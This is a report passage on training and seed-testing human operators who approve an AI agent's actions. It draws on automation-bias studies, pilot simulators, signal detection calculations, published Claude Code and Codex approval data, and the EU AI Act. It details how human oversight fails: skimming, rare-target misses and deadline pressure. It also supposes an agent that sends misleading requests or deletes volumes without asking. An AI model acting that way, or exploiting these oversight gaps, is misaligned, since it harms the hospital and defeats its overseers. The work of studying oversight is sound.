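The gain did not carry over to a different kind of failure. At the end of the session, the aid correctly raised an alarm but named the wrong fault. Overall, 74% of the students ordered the wrong repair, with almost no difference between the groups. Bahner and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment in which students trained with an aid that gave wrong diagnoses. Those students checked later diagnoses more thoroughly, but they didn't look for faults any more often when the aid raised no alarm.

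Bahner and colleagues conclude that training should cover each of the automation's functions and the ways it can fail. The hospital's agent could send a misleading request, or it could delete a volume without sending one. Practice with the first failure probably won't prepare an operator to notice the second.

Exercises in which the agent only crashes would leave out the more dangerous case, in which it gives a wrong answer. In another process-control experiment, people diagnosed faults much less accurately when the aid gave a wrong answer than when it stopped working. A crash is obvious, so the operator knows they have to do the work themselves.

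### How long the effect of one failure lasts

A single failure can affect how people work for at least a couple of hours. *Misuse of automation*, by Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, reports an experiment with 88 students using the same simulation. Half of them saw a wrong diagnosis at the start of the working session. After five or 20 correct diagnoses, the aid gave everyone a wrong one. Nine of the 44 students who had not seen the earlier failure accepted it, compared with two of the 44 who had, a difference of 16 percentage points (95% confidence interval roughly 2 to 30).

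The students' trust in the aid fell sharply after the first failure and took about 20 correct diagnoses to recover. Their checking did not decline as their trust returned. Among students who completed all 20 diagnoses, those who had experienced the early failure opened 97% of the readings needed to verify each one, compared with 92% for the others. A hospital that only asked operators how much they trusted the agent could therefore misjudge whether they were still checking it.

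Reichenbach and colleagues used the same kind of failure both times, so their result doesn't show that the caution would extend to a new kind. The longest sessions lasted two hours, so it's unclear whether the effect would last through a month of correct requests.

The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, however, concludes that simple practice can't overcome complacency, and that neither training nor instructions can prevent automation bias. The two experiments are consistent with this if "prevent" means "eliminate", since some students accepted a wrong diagnosis even after encountering one before. But a fall from nine students in 44 to two is still a useful improvement. The hospital should expose operators to failures during training to reduce unsafe approvals, but keep the technical limits on what the agent can delete.

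### Checking without taking in the answer

An operator can perform every step of a check and still miss what it shows. In the experiment by Reichenbach and colleagues, eleven students accepted the final wrong diagnosis. Five of them had opened all the readings that contradicted it, but only one could report those readings correctly. Three remembered the nitrogen flow as normal when it had been much too low.

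In another experiment with the same simulation, 18 of 42 students with an aid accepted a wrong diagnosis, though 11 of the 18 had opened every reading they needed. Students who caught the error had spent longer than usual on each reading, while those who missed it had spent their usual time, as if working through a routine. Thirteen of the 14 students without an aid identified the same fault correctly, so it was not especially hard to find.

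This is a problem for any training that rewards the act of checking. If the hospital gives trainees credit for opening the storage log, they may open it without reading it. The trainer could instead ask them to state what they found before they decide, for example "The pharmacy wrote to this volume at 21:40". The trainer should also change where the deciding fact appears in the log from one exercise to the next. These suggestions are based on how the students failed, and neither experiment tested them.

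### Emergencies that don't look like the exercise

Pilots practise emergencies regularly, often in exercises where they know what is coming. *How prepared is your pilot to deal with an emergency?* (2015), a press release from the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society, describes a test by Casner, Geven and Williams of whether this practice prepares pilots for real emergencies. Eighteen active Boeing 747 pilots flew in a realistic simulator, and all of them responded correctly when the emergencies matched those they had practised. They frequently struggled or made critical errors when the same emergencies came up in unfamiliar ways. The press release doesn't give error rates, so the size of the drop is unclear.

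Geven attributes this to ordinary drills leaving out practice in recognising an emergency in the different forms it can take. A pilot who has just heard "engine failure on take-off" in a briefing practises the response without working out what has failed. Pilots also respond more slowly to unexpected events, so response times from announced exercises are too short to use for planning.

An experiment in the Netherlands tested a remedy with 20 airline pilots. They spent about half an hour practising engine and rudder failures in a simulated light propeller aircraft largely unfamiliar to them. One group knew in advance what would fail and repeated the same runs in blocks. For the other group, the researchers mixed the failures and varied the wind and timing. These pilots knew only that something would go wrong before the first run of each pair.

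The pilots then faced a harder situation at a different airport. One engine slowly lost power, and later the rudder lost most of its effect, so they had to combine what they had practised and find a new way to land. Nine of the ten pilots with varied practice landed on the runway, compared with two of the ten with predictable practice. Four pilots in the predictable group lost control in the air.

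The experiment did not show that varied practice helps pilots cope with surprises in general. The two groups did not differ significantly in a separate test with a false airspeed reading, which neither had practised. With ten pilots in each group, the experiment could have missed a moderate benefit. Both tests came soon after the practice, so they don't show how long any benefit lasts.

Varied practice can look worse during training. The pilots in that group took longer to identify the failures in their practice sessions because nobody had told them the answer. A trainer who judged the two methods by response speed in those sessions would have picked the one that led to fewer successful landings.

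For the hospital, varied practice means teaching the same principle with different details. The principle might be that a volume the agent calls unused can still hold something another system needs. The other system is the pharmacy in one exercise and the laboratory in the next, and in a third the volume really is unused. The wording and timing of the request should change too. If the medication orders are always on volume 12, trainees will learn to refuse requests involving volume 12 instead of learning to check whether another system needs what a volume holds.

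Some training teaches people to handle the surprise itself. *Startle Effect Management* (Field, Boland and colleagues, 2018) describes a simple technique for crews to use when something unexpected happens, and a training session for it, both developed by the Dutch research organisation NLR and the airline KLM. An equivalent for the hospital might be to stop the countdown before reading the request. That works only if the operator has a control that stops the countdown. Without one, a calming routine would use up part of the half-minute.

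### Faster hands and shorter deadlines

Practice helps most with unnatural control mappings. In some experiments, three sessions greatly reduced their disadvantage, but practice doesn't eliminate it. In *Persistence of stimulus-response compatibility effects with extended practice*, Dutta and Proctor (1992) ran three experiments of eight sessions each, and people still responded faster with the natural mapping in all three. They conclude that the way people first learn to think of a task keeps affecting them, and that their fastest possible response appears to be faster with a natural mapping.

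A simple formula shows why practice would then narrow the gap without closing it. Suppose the response time after *n* sessions is

*T* = *f* + *e* / √*n*

where *f* is the shortest time the person could ever reach and *e* is the extra time that practice can remove. In an invented case, *f* is 350 milliseconds and *e* is 100 for the natural mapping, while *f* is 400 and *e* is 400 for the unnatural one.

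| Sessions | Natural mapping | Unnatural mapping | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 450 ms | 800 ms | 350 ms |
| 4 | 400 ms | 600 ms | 200 ms |
| 16 | 375 ms | 500 ms | 125 ms |
| 100 | 360 ms | 440 ms | 80 ms |

Most of the gain comes early, and the gap never falls below 50 milliseconds. Eight sessions are too few to show that real people have such a limit, because a gap that closes very slowly would look much the same. In either case, a mine or hospital that can spare only a few hours for training will not close the gap.

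A deadline can also bring back wrong presses that practice has reduced, as it did for the students with unnatural mappings in the experiment by Vu and colleagues. They had all practised with two seconds to answer, so the experiment doesn't show whether practising under the 600-millisecond limit would have helped.

The diffusion model from the section on time gives one possible reason. Practice raises *v*, the speed at which evidence builds up towards the right answer, while a deadline lowers *a*, the amount of evidence a person waits for. Suppose practice has raised *v* to 2 for a natural mapping and 1.2 for an unnatural one. When people can take their time (*a* = 2), the error rates are 0.03% and 0.8%, so a trainer would pass everyone and miss the weakness in the unnatural mapping. When people have to hurry (*a* = 0.75), the error rates rise to 4.7% and 14.2%.

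Practice with a deadline also lets operators learn what to read first. Researchers who studied stall training for pilots were similarly concerned that it might be hazardous if the simulator stalls that pilots handle at their own pace differ too much from surprises where they can't choose the pace. But an operator who starts with a very short deadline may learn to press "allow" without reading, which usually works because most requests are harmless. It seems safer to begin without a deadline, then introduce one and shorten it once the operator reliably finds the fact that decides whether to allow a request.

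### Work the operator no longer does

Operators who refuse a deletion or stop the agent may have to finish the job by hand. If the agent normally does that work, they get little practice at it. Researchers call the resulting drop in performance the out-of-the-loop problem.

In the experiment with 42 aided students, participants first managed the life-support system by hand, then worked with one of three aids, and finally managed without it. One aid only diagnosed faults, the second also recommended what to do, and the third also carried out the repair. Students who had used either of the first two aids were better at keeping the system within its limits at the end than at the start. Those whose aid had carried out the repairs showed no comparable improvement, though their ability to diagnose faults did not suffer significantly.

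These students missed out on practice rather than losing a skill they had mastered, and the experiment was far too short to show what happens over a year. But the results do suggest that people fall behind in the particular work the automation takes over. The hospital's operators might still recognise a full disk at once, but be slow to move a volume or restore a backup. An operator who doubts they could free the space themselves also has a reason to approve a deletion they are unsure about.

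### When the agent changes

Training on one version of an agent can leave operators with wrong expectations of the next. Suppose the hospital's old agent waited for an answer before deleting a volume, but the new one deletes it when the countdown ends. Operators who learned that doing nothing is safe will now lose volumes by doing nothing. The opposite change is less dangerous, because operators who hurry to refuse a deletion that would have waited lose only some time to think. The hospital should therefore look first for changes that make a previously safe habit harmful.

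A list of new features won't reveal all such changes. The supplier might replace the language model behind the agent without changing any buttons, and the new model might describe volumes more confidently or fail in different ways. Before an update goes live, the hospital can rerun its training exercises on the new version to see which failures remain and which are new. New kinds of failure matter because operators may miss them, like the students who learned to expect missed alarms and then accepted a wrong diagnosis.

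Operators also need to know which failures have been fixed. Reichenbach and colleagues found that after a failure, students kept checking thoroughly through the next 20 correct diagnoses. That caution is useful while the failure can recur, but after a repair, the extra checking may take seconds the operator needs for something else.

The buttons should stay where they are if possible. In key-pressing experiments, the benefits of practice carried over to related tasks when the responses stayed the same. When the responses changed, the benefits carried over only partly, and after longer practice. If a control has to change, operators should practise the new response under time pressure, mixed in with other tasks, because they may otherwise fall back on the old one when rushed. The hospital should also avoid running both versions at once, because operators would have to remember which version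 had sent each request, a mode problem that training can't fully remove.

### A training plan for the hospital

The plan below assumes that the hospital has already improved its requests, so that an operator needs about 28 of the 30 seconds. All exercises run on a copy of the servers. The five sessions take eight hours.

| Session | What operators do | Seeded failures | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
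| 1. First day, 90 minutes | Learn how the agent decides that a volume is unused. Predict the effect of 12 actions in ordinary and outage mode, then watch what happens | None | None |
| 2. Second day, 2 hours | Answer 20 requests and state what the storage log shows before each decision. Check for deletions between requests | Two false descriptions, one volume that also holds the backups, one deletion without a request | None |
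| 3. A week later, 2 hours | Handle three outages with phones ringing and other alarms | The same kinds with different systems, wording and timing, unannounced. One outage has none | 2 minutes, then 1 |
| 4. Same week, 1 hour | Answer 40 requests. Stop a running batch from the phone and from the main screen | Four, at irregular intervals | 45 seconds, then 30 |
| 5. Third week, 90 minutes | Free disk space and restore a volume by hand | The agent is unavailable | The longest outage the hospital can accept |
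| Refresher every 3 months, 45 minutes | Handle one new outage, partly without the agent | One familiar kind and one new kind | 30 seconds |
| Before each update goes live | Practise whatever has changed | Any new failures found in the replay | 30 seconds |

Experiments support some parts of this plan, and the rest is judgement:

| Part of the plan | Basis |
|---|---|
| Operators meet failures as well as hearing about them | Evidence from students in the life-support simulation |
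| Failures include both misleading requests and missing ones | Evidence from the same simulation, applied to an agent by analogy |
| Exercises vary and come unannounced | Evidence from pilots in simulators |
| Operators practise without the agent | Limited evidence from the life-support simulation |
| Operators state what they found in the log | Judgement, based on students who looked without taking it in |
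| The deadline gets shorter in steps | Judgement |
| Length and number of sessions, number of failures, refresher interval, retraining after updates | Judgement |

In the second session, one in five exercises contains a failure, the same proportion as the missed faults in the training by Bahner and colleagues. Real requests will probably be harmful far less often, and the trainer should tell operators this. The trainer also has to include enough harmless requests and discuss the ones that operators refused, because an operator who refuses everything would catch every harmful request but prolong every outage.

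Operators need refreshers because they may rarely meet a harmful request at work. If one request in 500 is harmful and an operator answers 160 requests a year, the chance that none of them is harmful is 0.998¹⁶⁰, or about 73%. Most operators would then have only their training to remind them what a failure looks like. The three-month interval is a starting guess, and the hospital should shorten it if operators miss failures in a refresher that they caught in the third session.

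The trainer should leave at least one kind of failure out of the exercises entirely, so that an assessor can later test whether operators can recognise a failure that nobody has shown them.

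## Test the operators and keep checking in service

Operators who did well in training may still miss harmful requests on an ordinary night. To find out how many they miss, the hospital has to plant some in a seeded test. The assessor counts how many harmful requests and how many harmless ones the operator refuses.

The evidence comes from people who supervise software agents, mostly ones used for programming. The calculations work for any supervised machine if someone can count correct and mistaken refusals, but the catch rates don't apply to cockpits or mines.

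### A dangerous command in an ordinary session

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a seeded test with 1,053 paid professional testers, who used Claude Code, the company's coding agent, in an environment set up for the study. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did no damage because only the displayed text had changed. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what.

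The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%. An automated check called auto mode blocked 937 of them, or 89%. Anthropic published these figures when it made auto mode the default, so it had an interest in auto mode comparing well. The testers also had no project of their own to lose, which may have made them less careful than people at work. Anthropic does not report how many harmless prompts the testers refused.

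The hospital could copy the method. The storage system would delete nothing in response to a seeded request, whatever the operator pressed, so the test could run during a normal shift with the usual screen, countdown and workload. The assessor should keep seeded requests out of real outages, when half a minute spent on a fake request might delay the answer to a real one. It is safer to test how operators handle outages on the copy of the servers used in the training sessions.

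Operators should know that the hospital plants test requests, but not when. An operator may then assume that an odd request is a test and approve it without much thought. Whenever an operator misses a planted request, discussing it with them as if the deletion had happened gives them a reason to treat each request as real.

The seeds should cover all four kinds of misjudgement: wrong effect, wrong scope, wrong mode and wrong belief about a control. They should also include the kind of failure that the trainer left out of the exercises, and a deletion that the agent makes without asking. The assessor measures how long the operator takes to notice and stop the deletion.

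### What the score depends on

A test score depends heavily on which failures the assessor plants. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people each completed six short programming tasks with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code had a silent defect, meaning one that the checks provided with the task did not reveal. Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects with a recorded outcome. The share they fixed ranged from 8% for one task to 75% for another, a difference the researchers had not noticed when they piloted the tasks.

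If the hospital's score rises from 60% to 80% between two tests, the second test may just have used easier failures. To compare results over time, the assessor needs to reuse some failures with new names and details, and try each new failure on several people before using it.

It also helps to record how far each check got. In 65 of the 71 cases, participants did some checking beyond the required minimum. In 40, they examined a risk that the task itself raised, and in 35 they produced evidence that could have exposed the defect. They recognised the defect in 30 of those cases and fixed it in 26. (Two more fixes came by other routes.)

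In one task, the agent's code added up a customer's charges but ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example would not have revealed the error, but testing a charge with an equal refund would have, because the balance should then be zero. An operator who never thinks of such a test needs different help from one who runs it and misreads the result. At the hospital, the first kind of operator might never open the storage log, while the second opens it and overlooks the pharmacy's entry.

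Participants' confidence ratings were little help in finding the failures. In 34 of the 43 cases where they missed the defect, they rated their confidence in the finished work 4 or 5 out of 5.

Testing also changes how people work. After three tasks, participants saw how their solutions had done, and the share of silent defects they fixed rose from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second. Dissanayake and colleagues found that people did not check more often in the second round, but their checks were better targeted and they recognised more of the defects. This gives the hospital a good reason to share operators' results with them. It also makes the first test the best measure of how they worked before testing.

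### Better judgement or more refusals

An operator can catch more harmful requests by telling them apart from harmless ones more accurately, or just by refusing more requests overall. Signal detection theory provides a separate measure of each.

Let *H* be the share of unsafe requests the operator refuses (hits) and *F* the share of harmless requests they refuse (false alarms). The function *z* converts a share into a position on the standard normal curve, so that *z*(0.5) is 0 and *z*(0.84) is about 1. Then

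*d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

*c* = −(*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)) / 2

Sensitivity, *d′*, is zero when the operator refuses unsafe and harmless requests equally often, and it rises as the operator gets better at telling the two apart. The criterion, *c*, is positive when the operator is biased towards approving, and it falls as the operator becomes more willing to refuse.

In the approval study by Hossain and colleagues, volunteers shown the plain request refused 54 of 120 unsafe actions and 10 of 120 harmless ones. Since *z*(0.450) is −0.126 and *z*(0.083) is −1.383, *d′* is 1.26 and *c* is 0.75. The last two columns of the table are calculations from the pooled counts for each display, not results from the study.

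| Display | Unsafe requests refused | Harmless requests refused | *d′* | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 45.0% | 8.3% | 1.26 | 0.75 |
| With exact details | 56.7% | 10.0% | 1.45 | 0.56 |
| With restriction and log | 67.5% | 12.5% | 1.60 | 0.35 |
| Ledger | 75.8% | 14.2% | 1.77 | 0.19 |

From the plain request to the ledger, sensitivity rises and the criterion falls, so part of the gain is a greater readiness to refuse. Changing one value at a time gives an idea of how large each part is:

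| Volunteers with | Unsafe requests refused | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| The plain request's *d′* and *c* | 45% | 8% |
| The ledger's *d′* and the plain request's *c* | 55% | 5% |
| The plain request's *d′* and the ledger's *c* | 67% | 21% |
| The ledger's *d′* and *c* | 76% | 14% |

Better discrimination (higher sensitivity) alone would have raised the catch rate by about 10 percentage points, and greater readiness to refuse (a lower criterion) alone by about 22. The evidence for the lower criterion is also stronger. If every decision were independent, the 95% confidence interval would be about −0.02 to 1.06 for the rise in sensitivity and 0.30 to 0.84 for the fall in the criterion. The real intervals are probably wider, because each volunteer made 12 decisions, which may not be independent.

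Greater readiness to refuse is desirable if losing the medication orders is much worse than a longer outage. But the hospital could get some of that effect by telling operators to refuse when in doubt, without building a ledger.

The missing figure in Anthropic's test, the share of harmless prompts that testers refused, matters because *d′* depends on it. If they refused 3%, catching 13.6% of the dangerous prompts would give a *d′* of 0.78, which is poor but well above guessing. If they refused 10%, *d′* would be 0.18, and they could barely tell dangerous prompts from harmless ones.

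### When one request in 100 is unsafe

Half the requests in the study by Hossain and colleagues were unsafe. A working agent should do much better than that, and when unsafe requests are rare, most refusals are mistakes. If a share *p* of requests is unsafe, the chance that a refused request really was unsafe is

*pH* / (*pH* + (1 − *p*)*F*)

Suppose one request in 100 is unsafe, and operators refuse unsafe and harmless requests at the same rates as in the ledger study. Out of every 100 requests, they would refuse about 15, on average 0.76 unsafe ones and 14 harmless ones, so only about one refusal in twenty would be correct.

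With the plain request, operators refuse less often, about nine times in 100, but again only one refusal in twenty is right. The share is the same because operators were about 5.4 times as likely to refuse an unsafe request as a harmless one with either display. The ledger's advantage is that fewer of the approved requests would be unsafe, about one in 350 compared with one in 170 for the plain request.

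Operators who caught as many unsafe requests as the ledger group would have to refuse fewer than 0.8% of the harmless ones for half of their refusals to be right. Few people could keep that up. If about 14 of every 15 refusals only prolong the work, operators will probably start to refuse less often, or someone will switch the requests off.

Automated checks can have much lower false-alarm rates. In Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an early version of the check wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real actions by employees' agents. It missed 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had gone further than the user wanted, though with so small a sample the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. At the measured rates, if one action in 100 were unsafe, about two-thirds of the check's blocks would be correct. Anthropic also warned that switching to the check was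 arguably a step backwards for someone who carefully reviews every action.

These figures support running an automated check first, so that fewer harmless requests reach the operator. They don't show how well the operator would judge the remaining requests.

### Why people miss rare targets

People also miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. Psychologists call this the prevalence effect and have studied it mainly in visual search, such as looking for weapons in X-ray images of luggage. Reading an approval request is a different task, but signal detection theory gives a reason to expect a similar effect.

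To keep the total cost of errors as low as possible, an operator should set the criterion at

*c* = ln( ((1 − *p*) / *p*) × (cost of a needless refusal / cost of a miss) ) / *d′*

where ln is the natural logarithm. Take an operator with the ledger group's *d′* of 1.77 who considers both errors equally bad. If half the requests are unsafe, the best criterion is 0, and the operator catches 81% of them. If one in 100 is unsafe, it is 2.59, and the operator catches 4%. They can tell the requests apart as well as before, but they approve almost everything because that keeps the number of errors lowest.

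If a miss is 99 times as bad as a needless refusal, the best criterion returns to 0 when one action in 100 is harmful. The hospital should tell operators how much worse a lost volume is than a longer outage so that they can take this into account.

Anthropic's testers saw only one dangerous command among many ordinary ones, and their results fit the expected pattern. They caught about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session, but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more other prompts. The drop could come from habit or tiredness as well as from a changed estimate of the danger, and people with long sessions may have worked differently from the start. The testers' overall catch rate was far below the 45% for the plain request in the study by Hossain and colleagues, but that gap doesn't measure the effect of rarity, because the people, tasks and commands also differed.

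A recent failure may make people more careful, though perhaps not for long. In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a task in which the agent's code had visibly failed. When a task with correct code came in between, they fixed one of 11. The second figure comes from only six people, and the researchers treat the result as suggestive.

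If vigilance does fade this fast, a test that packs its seeds close together and tells operators about each miss immediately will score them too highly. The hospital needs both a session with many seeds, to show whether operators can recognise a harmful request at all, and occasional seeds during normal work, to show whether they still do so when they aren't expecting one.

### How many seeded actions are enough

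Catching ten seeded actions out of ten sounds reassuring, but an operator who misses one harmful action in five would do that about 11% of the time. To claim with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below 5%, the assessor needs so many seeds that an operator who misses 5% would rarely catch them all:

0.95ⁿ ≤ 0.05

The smallest whole number that satisfies this is 59, so the operator has to catch 59 seeded actions without a miss.

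This is a hard test to pass even for a very good operator. Someone who misses only 1% of harmful actions would still miss at least one of the 59 almost half the time. Allowing a miss or two is fairer, but it takes more seeds to support the same claim:

| Misses allowed | Seeds needed | Chance that an operator who misses 1% passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 55% |
| 1 | 93 | 76% |
| 2 | 124 | 87% |

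The assessor has to choose the row before the test. Adding seeds after a miss until the result looks good enough would make the 95% meaningless.

If one request in 20 is a seed, an operator must review 1,180 requests to see 59 seeds. At 33 seconds per request, the time volunteers typically spent with the ledger, that takes about 11 hours. If one request in 100 is a seed, it takes more than 54 hours. A hospital operator who answers 160 requests a year would see only eight seeds a year at one in 20, so testing each operator this thoroughly during normal work would take over seven years.

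The hospital can pool the results of ten operators, but the pooled result describes the team rather than any one operator. Each operator would see about six seeds, and one who misses 30% of harmful actions would still catch all six about 12% of the time. The calculation also assumes that the seeds resemble the harmful requests operators will face. For example, catching 59 misleading descriptions in a row doesn't show that someone would catch deletions that arrive without a request.

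Estimating the rate of needless refusals also requires enough cases. If an operator refuses 14 of 100 harmless requests, the true rate could be from about 9% to 22%.

### What people say they do when they are in a hurry

Tests cover only a few hours, so the hospital also needs to know how people supervise agents the rest of the time. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, researchers interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026. They turned the recurring answers into a survey, which 115 other practitioners completed. Of these, 107 answered the questions about permission requests.

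In the survey, 48% said they read permission requests carefully, 34% said they skim them, and 21% said they approve by default. A third had become less careful over time. Forty-two percent said that lack of time, tiredness or too much information sometimes makes them cut short or skip their review of the reasoning that agents display.

The interviews better show how a deadline affects operators. One practitioner with three hours to deliver something said, "I'm not going to read anything," and described testing the result afterwards and shipping it if it worked. Another approved an action expecting one thing and then watched the agent do something else. An approval log would not reveal that misjudgement.

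In interviews before their experiment, Dissanayake and colleagues asked 12 regular users of generative AI to recall times they had acted on an AI system's output without evaluating it carefully. The users said they checked less when they were short of time, when little was at stake, or when the system had been doing well. Some did this deliberately, but one said, "If I am really busy, I might not even realize" it was happening. Several noticed only when the output turned out to be wrong.

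If people don't notice that they have stopped checking, surveys will understate how often it happens. Both groups of volunteers were also small or self-selected, so the percentages are only rough. The practitioners came through professional contacts and online communities, where people with strong views on agents may be more likely to respond.

In the survey, 77% of respondents said they look more closely at requests to write or delete something or to gain wider access. People may be less watchful when a harmful request looks like routine work, such as sending report.csv to an approved auditor. A test whose seeds are all deletions could miss this weakness.

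### Why a high approval rate proves nothing

Agent developers also publish figures from real use. Anthropic reported in August 2026 that users approve 97% of permission prompts in Claude Code, and its earlier article on auto mode gave 93%. The company takes the 97% as a sign that many users click without reading. That may be right, but the figure can't show it. These three invented operators all approve 97% of requests:

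| Operator | Unsafe requests | Unsafe requests caught | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never makes a mistake | 3% | 100% | 0% |
| Catches as many as Anthropic's testers | 1% | 13.6% | 2.9% |
| Refuses 3% at random | 1% | 3% | 3% |

An operator's approval rate depends on how often requests are unsafe, how many of the unsafe ones the operator catches, and how many harmless ones they refuse. Without a seeded test, nobody can work out the last two from the approval rate.

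An automated reviewer can approve almost every request and still check carefully. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a feature of OpenAI's coding agent Codex in which a second agent answers the approval requests. In a snapshot of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI, 720 would have interrupted the user in manual mode. The reviewer approved 713 of them, or 99%. In a separate test on synthetic cases where the agent overstepped, the reviewer refused 90%. Both figures describe software and don't measure how carefully people review.

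Refusals can be just as hard to interpret. Anthropic found that users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents before it starts work, compared with 3% of permission prompts. Users evidently can push back, but they may reject a plan because they prefer a different design, not because they have spotted a danger.

How often people interrupt an agent gives some information about those who no longer approve each step. According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), newer users of Claude Code let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.

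Anthropic suggests that experienced users have moved from approving each action to watching and stepping in. The figures fit that explanation, but they don't show that stepping in prevents harm. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32% of interruptions), and another 17% of interruptions came when the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. An AI model assigned these reasons. The data also come from a single company's product, and people who stay for 750 sessions may have been more trusting from the start.

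Counts of approvals and interruptions are worth recording only if the hospital also records the time of each answer and the effect of the action. Otherwise, a stop two seconds before a deletion would look the same as one two minutes after it.

### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires providers of AI systems that it classifies as high-risk, such as those used to select job applicants, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. According to Mitchell and colleagues' summary of these requirements, overseers must be able to watch for anomalies, stay alert to automation bias and interpret the system's output. They must also be able to disregard, override or reverse that output and intervene in the system's operation. Article 14 of the Act, which sets out the requirements, mentions a stop button or similar procedure that halts the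 system in a safe state.

Article 14 requires oversight to match the system's risks, autonomy and setting, but it sets no minimum for the share of harmful actions an overseer must catch or the time they must have. Mitchell and colleagues object that such frameworks contain little about whether people can realistically meet the requirements at each decision. A system could have a refuse button, a stop button and a warning about automation bias, and its operators could still catch only one dangerous command in seven. Results from seeded tests would be far better evidence that the oversight is effective than a list of features.

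These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU postponed them. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for systems that count as high-risk because of their use, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices. An agent that only clears disk space may fall outside both groups, even in a hospital, so the hospital would have to check how the law classifies it.

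### Signs that the arrangement needs a redesign

Between tests, the hospital can watch for three changes in its records. Each can have a harmless explanation, so it is a reason to investigate before changing anything.

| Sign | Possible harmless explanation | How to find out |
|---|---|---|
| Review times fall | Operators have learned where to look | Plant seeds and see whether the catch rate holds |
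| Operators approve every request of some kind | All of those requests are harmless | Check a sample of the effects and plant a harmful request of that kind |
| Stops come after the effect has begun | The operator could see the problem only then | Compare the time of the first sign with the time of the stop |

**Falling review times** are most informative when the hospital compares each operator's times with their own usual times. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it. Participants also tended to rate themselves as more thorough when they spent longer than usual on a task, but comparing ratings between people revealed little. Some answers are too fast for anyone. If the hospital's request takes 12 seconds to read, an operator who approves it after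 three can't have read it.

Uniform approvals are a poor reason for a hospital to let the software learn to stop asking. *Let the Agent Do It?* advises against treating repeated approvals as a preference, because they may come from tiredness or pressure to deliver. If a review of the effects shows that a kind of request is harmless, the hospital can write a rule allowing it. If operators also approve seeded harmful requests of that kind, the approval step isn't protecting anything.

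**Late stops** mean that operators notice problems but have too little time to prevent them. If 12 of 20 stops in a month come after the agent has finished deleting, more training is unlikely to help much. The agent has to wait longer before it acts, or its deletions have to be reversible.

The pattern of misses in the seeded tests helps show what needs changing. An operator who misses seeds that colleagues catch probably needs more practice or a lighter workload. If several operators miss the same seed, the key fact is probably hard to spot in the request. The hospital should then change the request and repeat the test with operators who haven't seen that seed.
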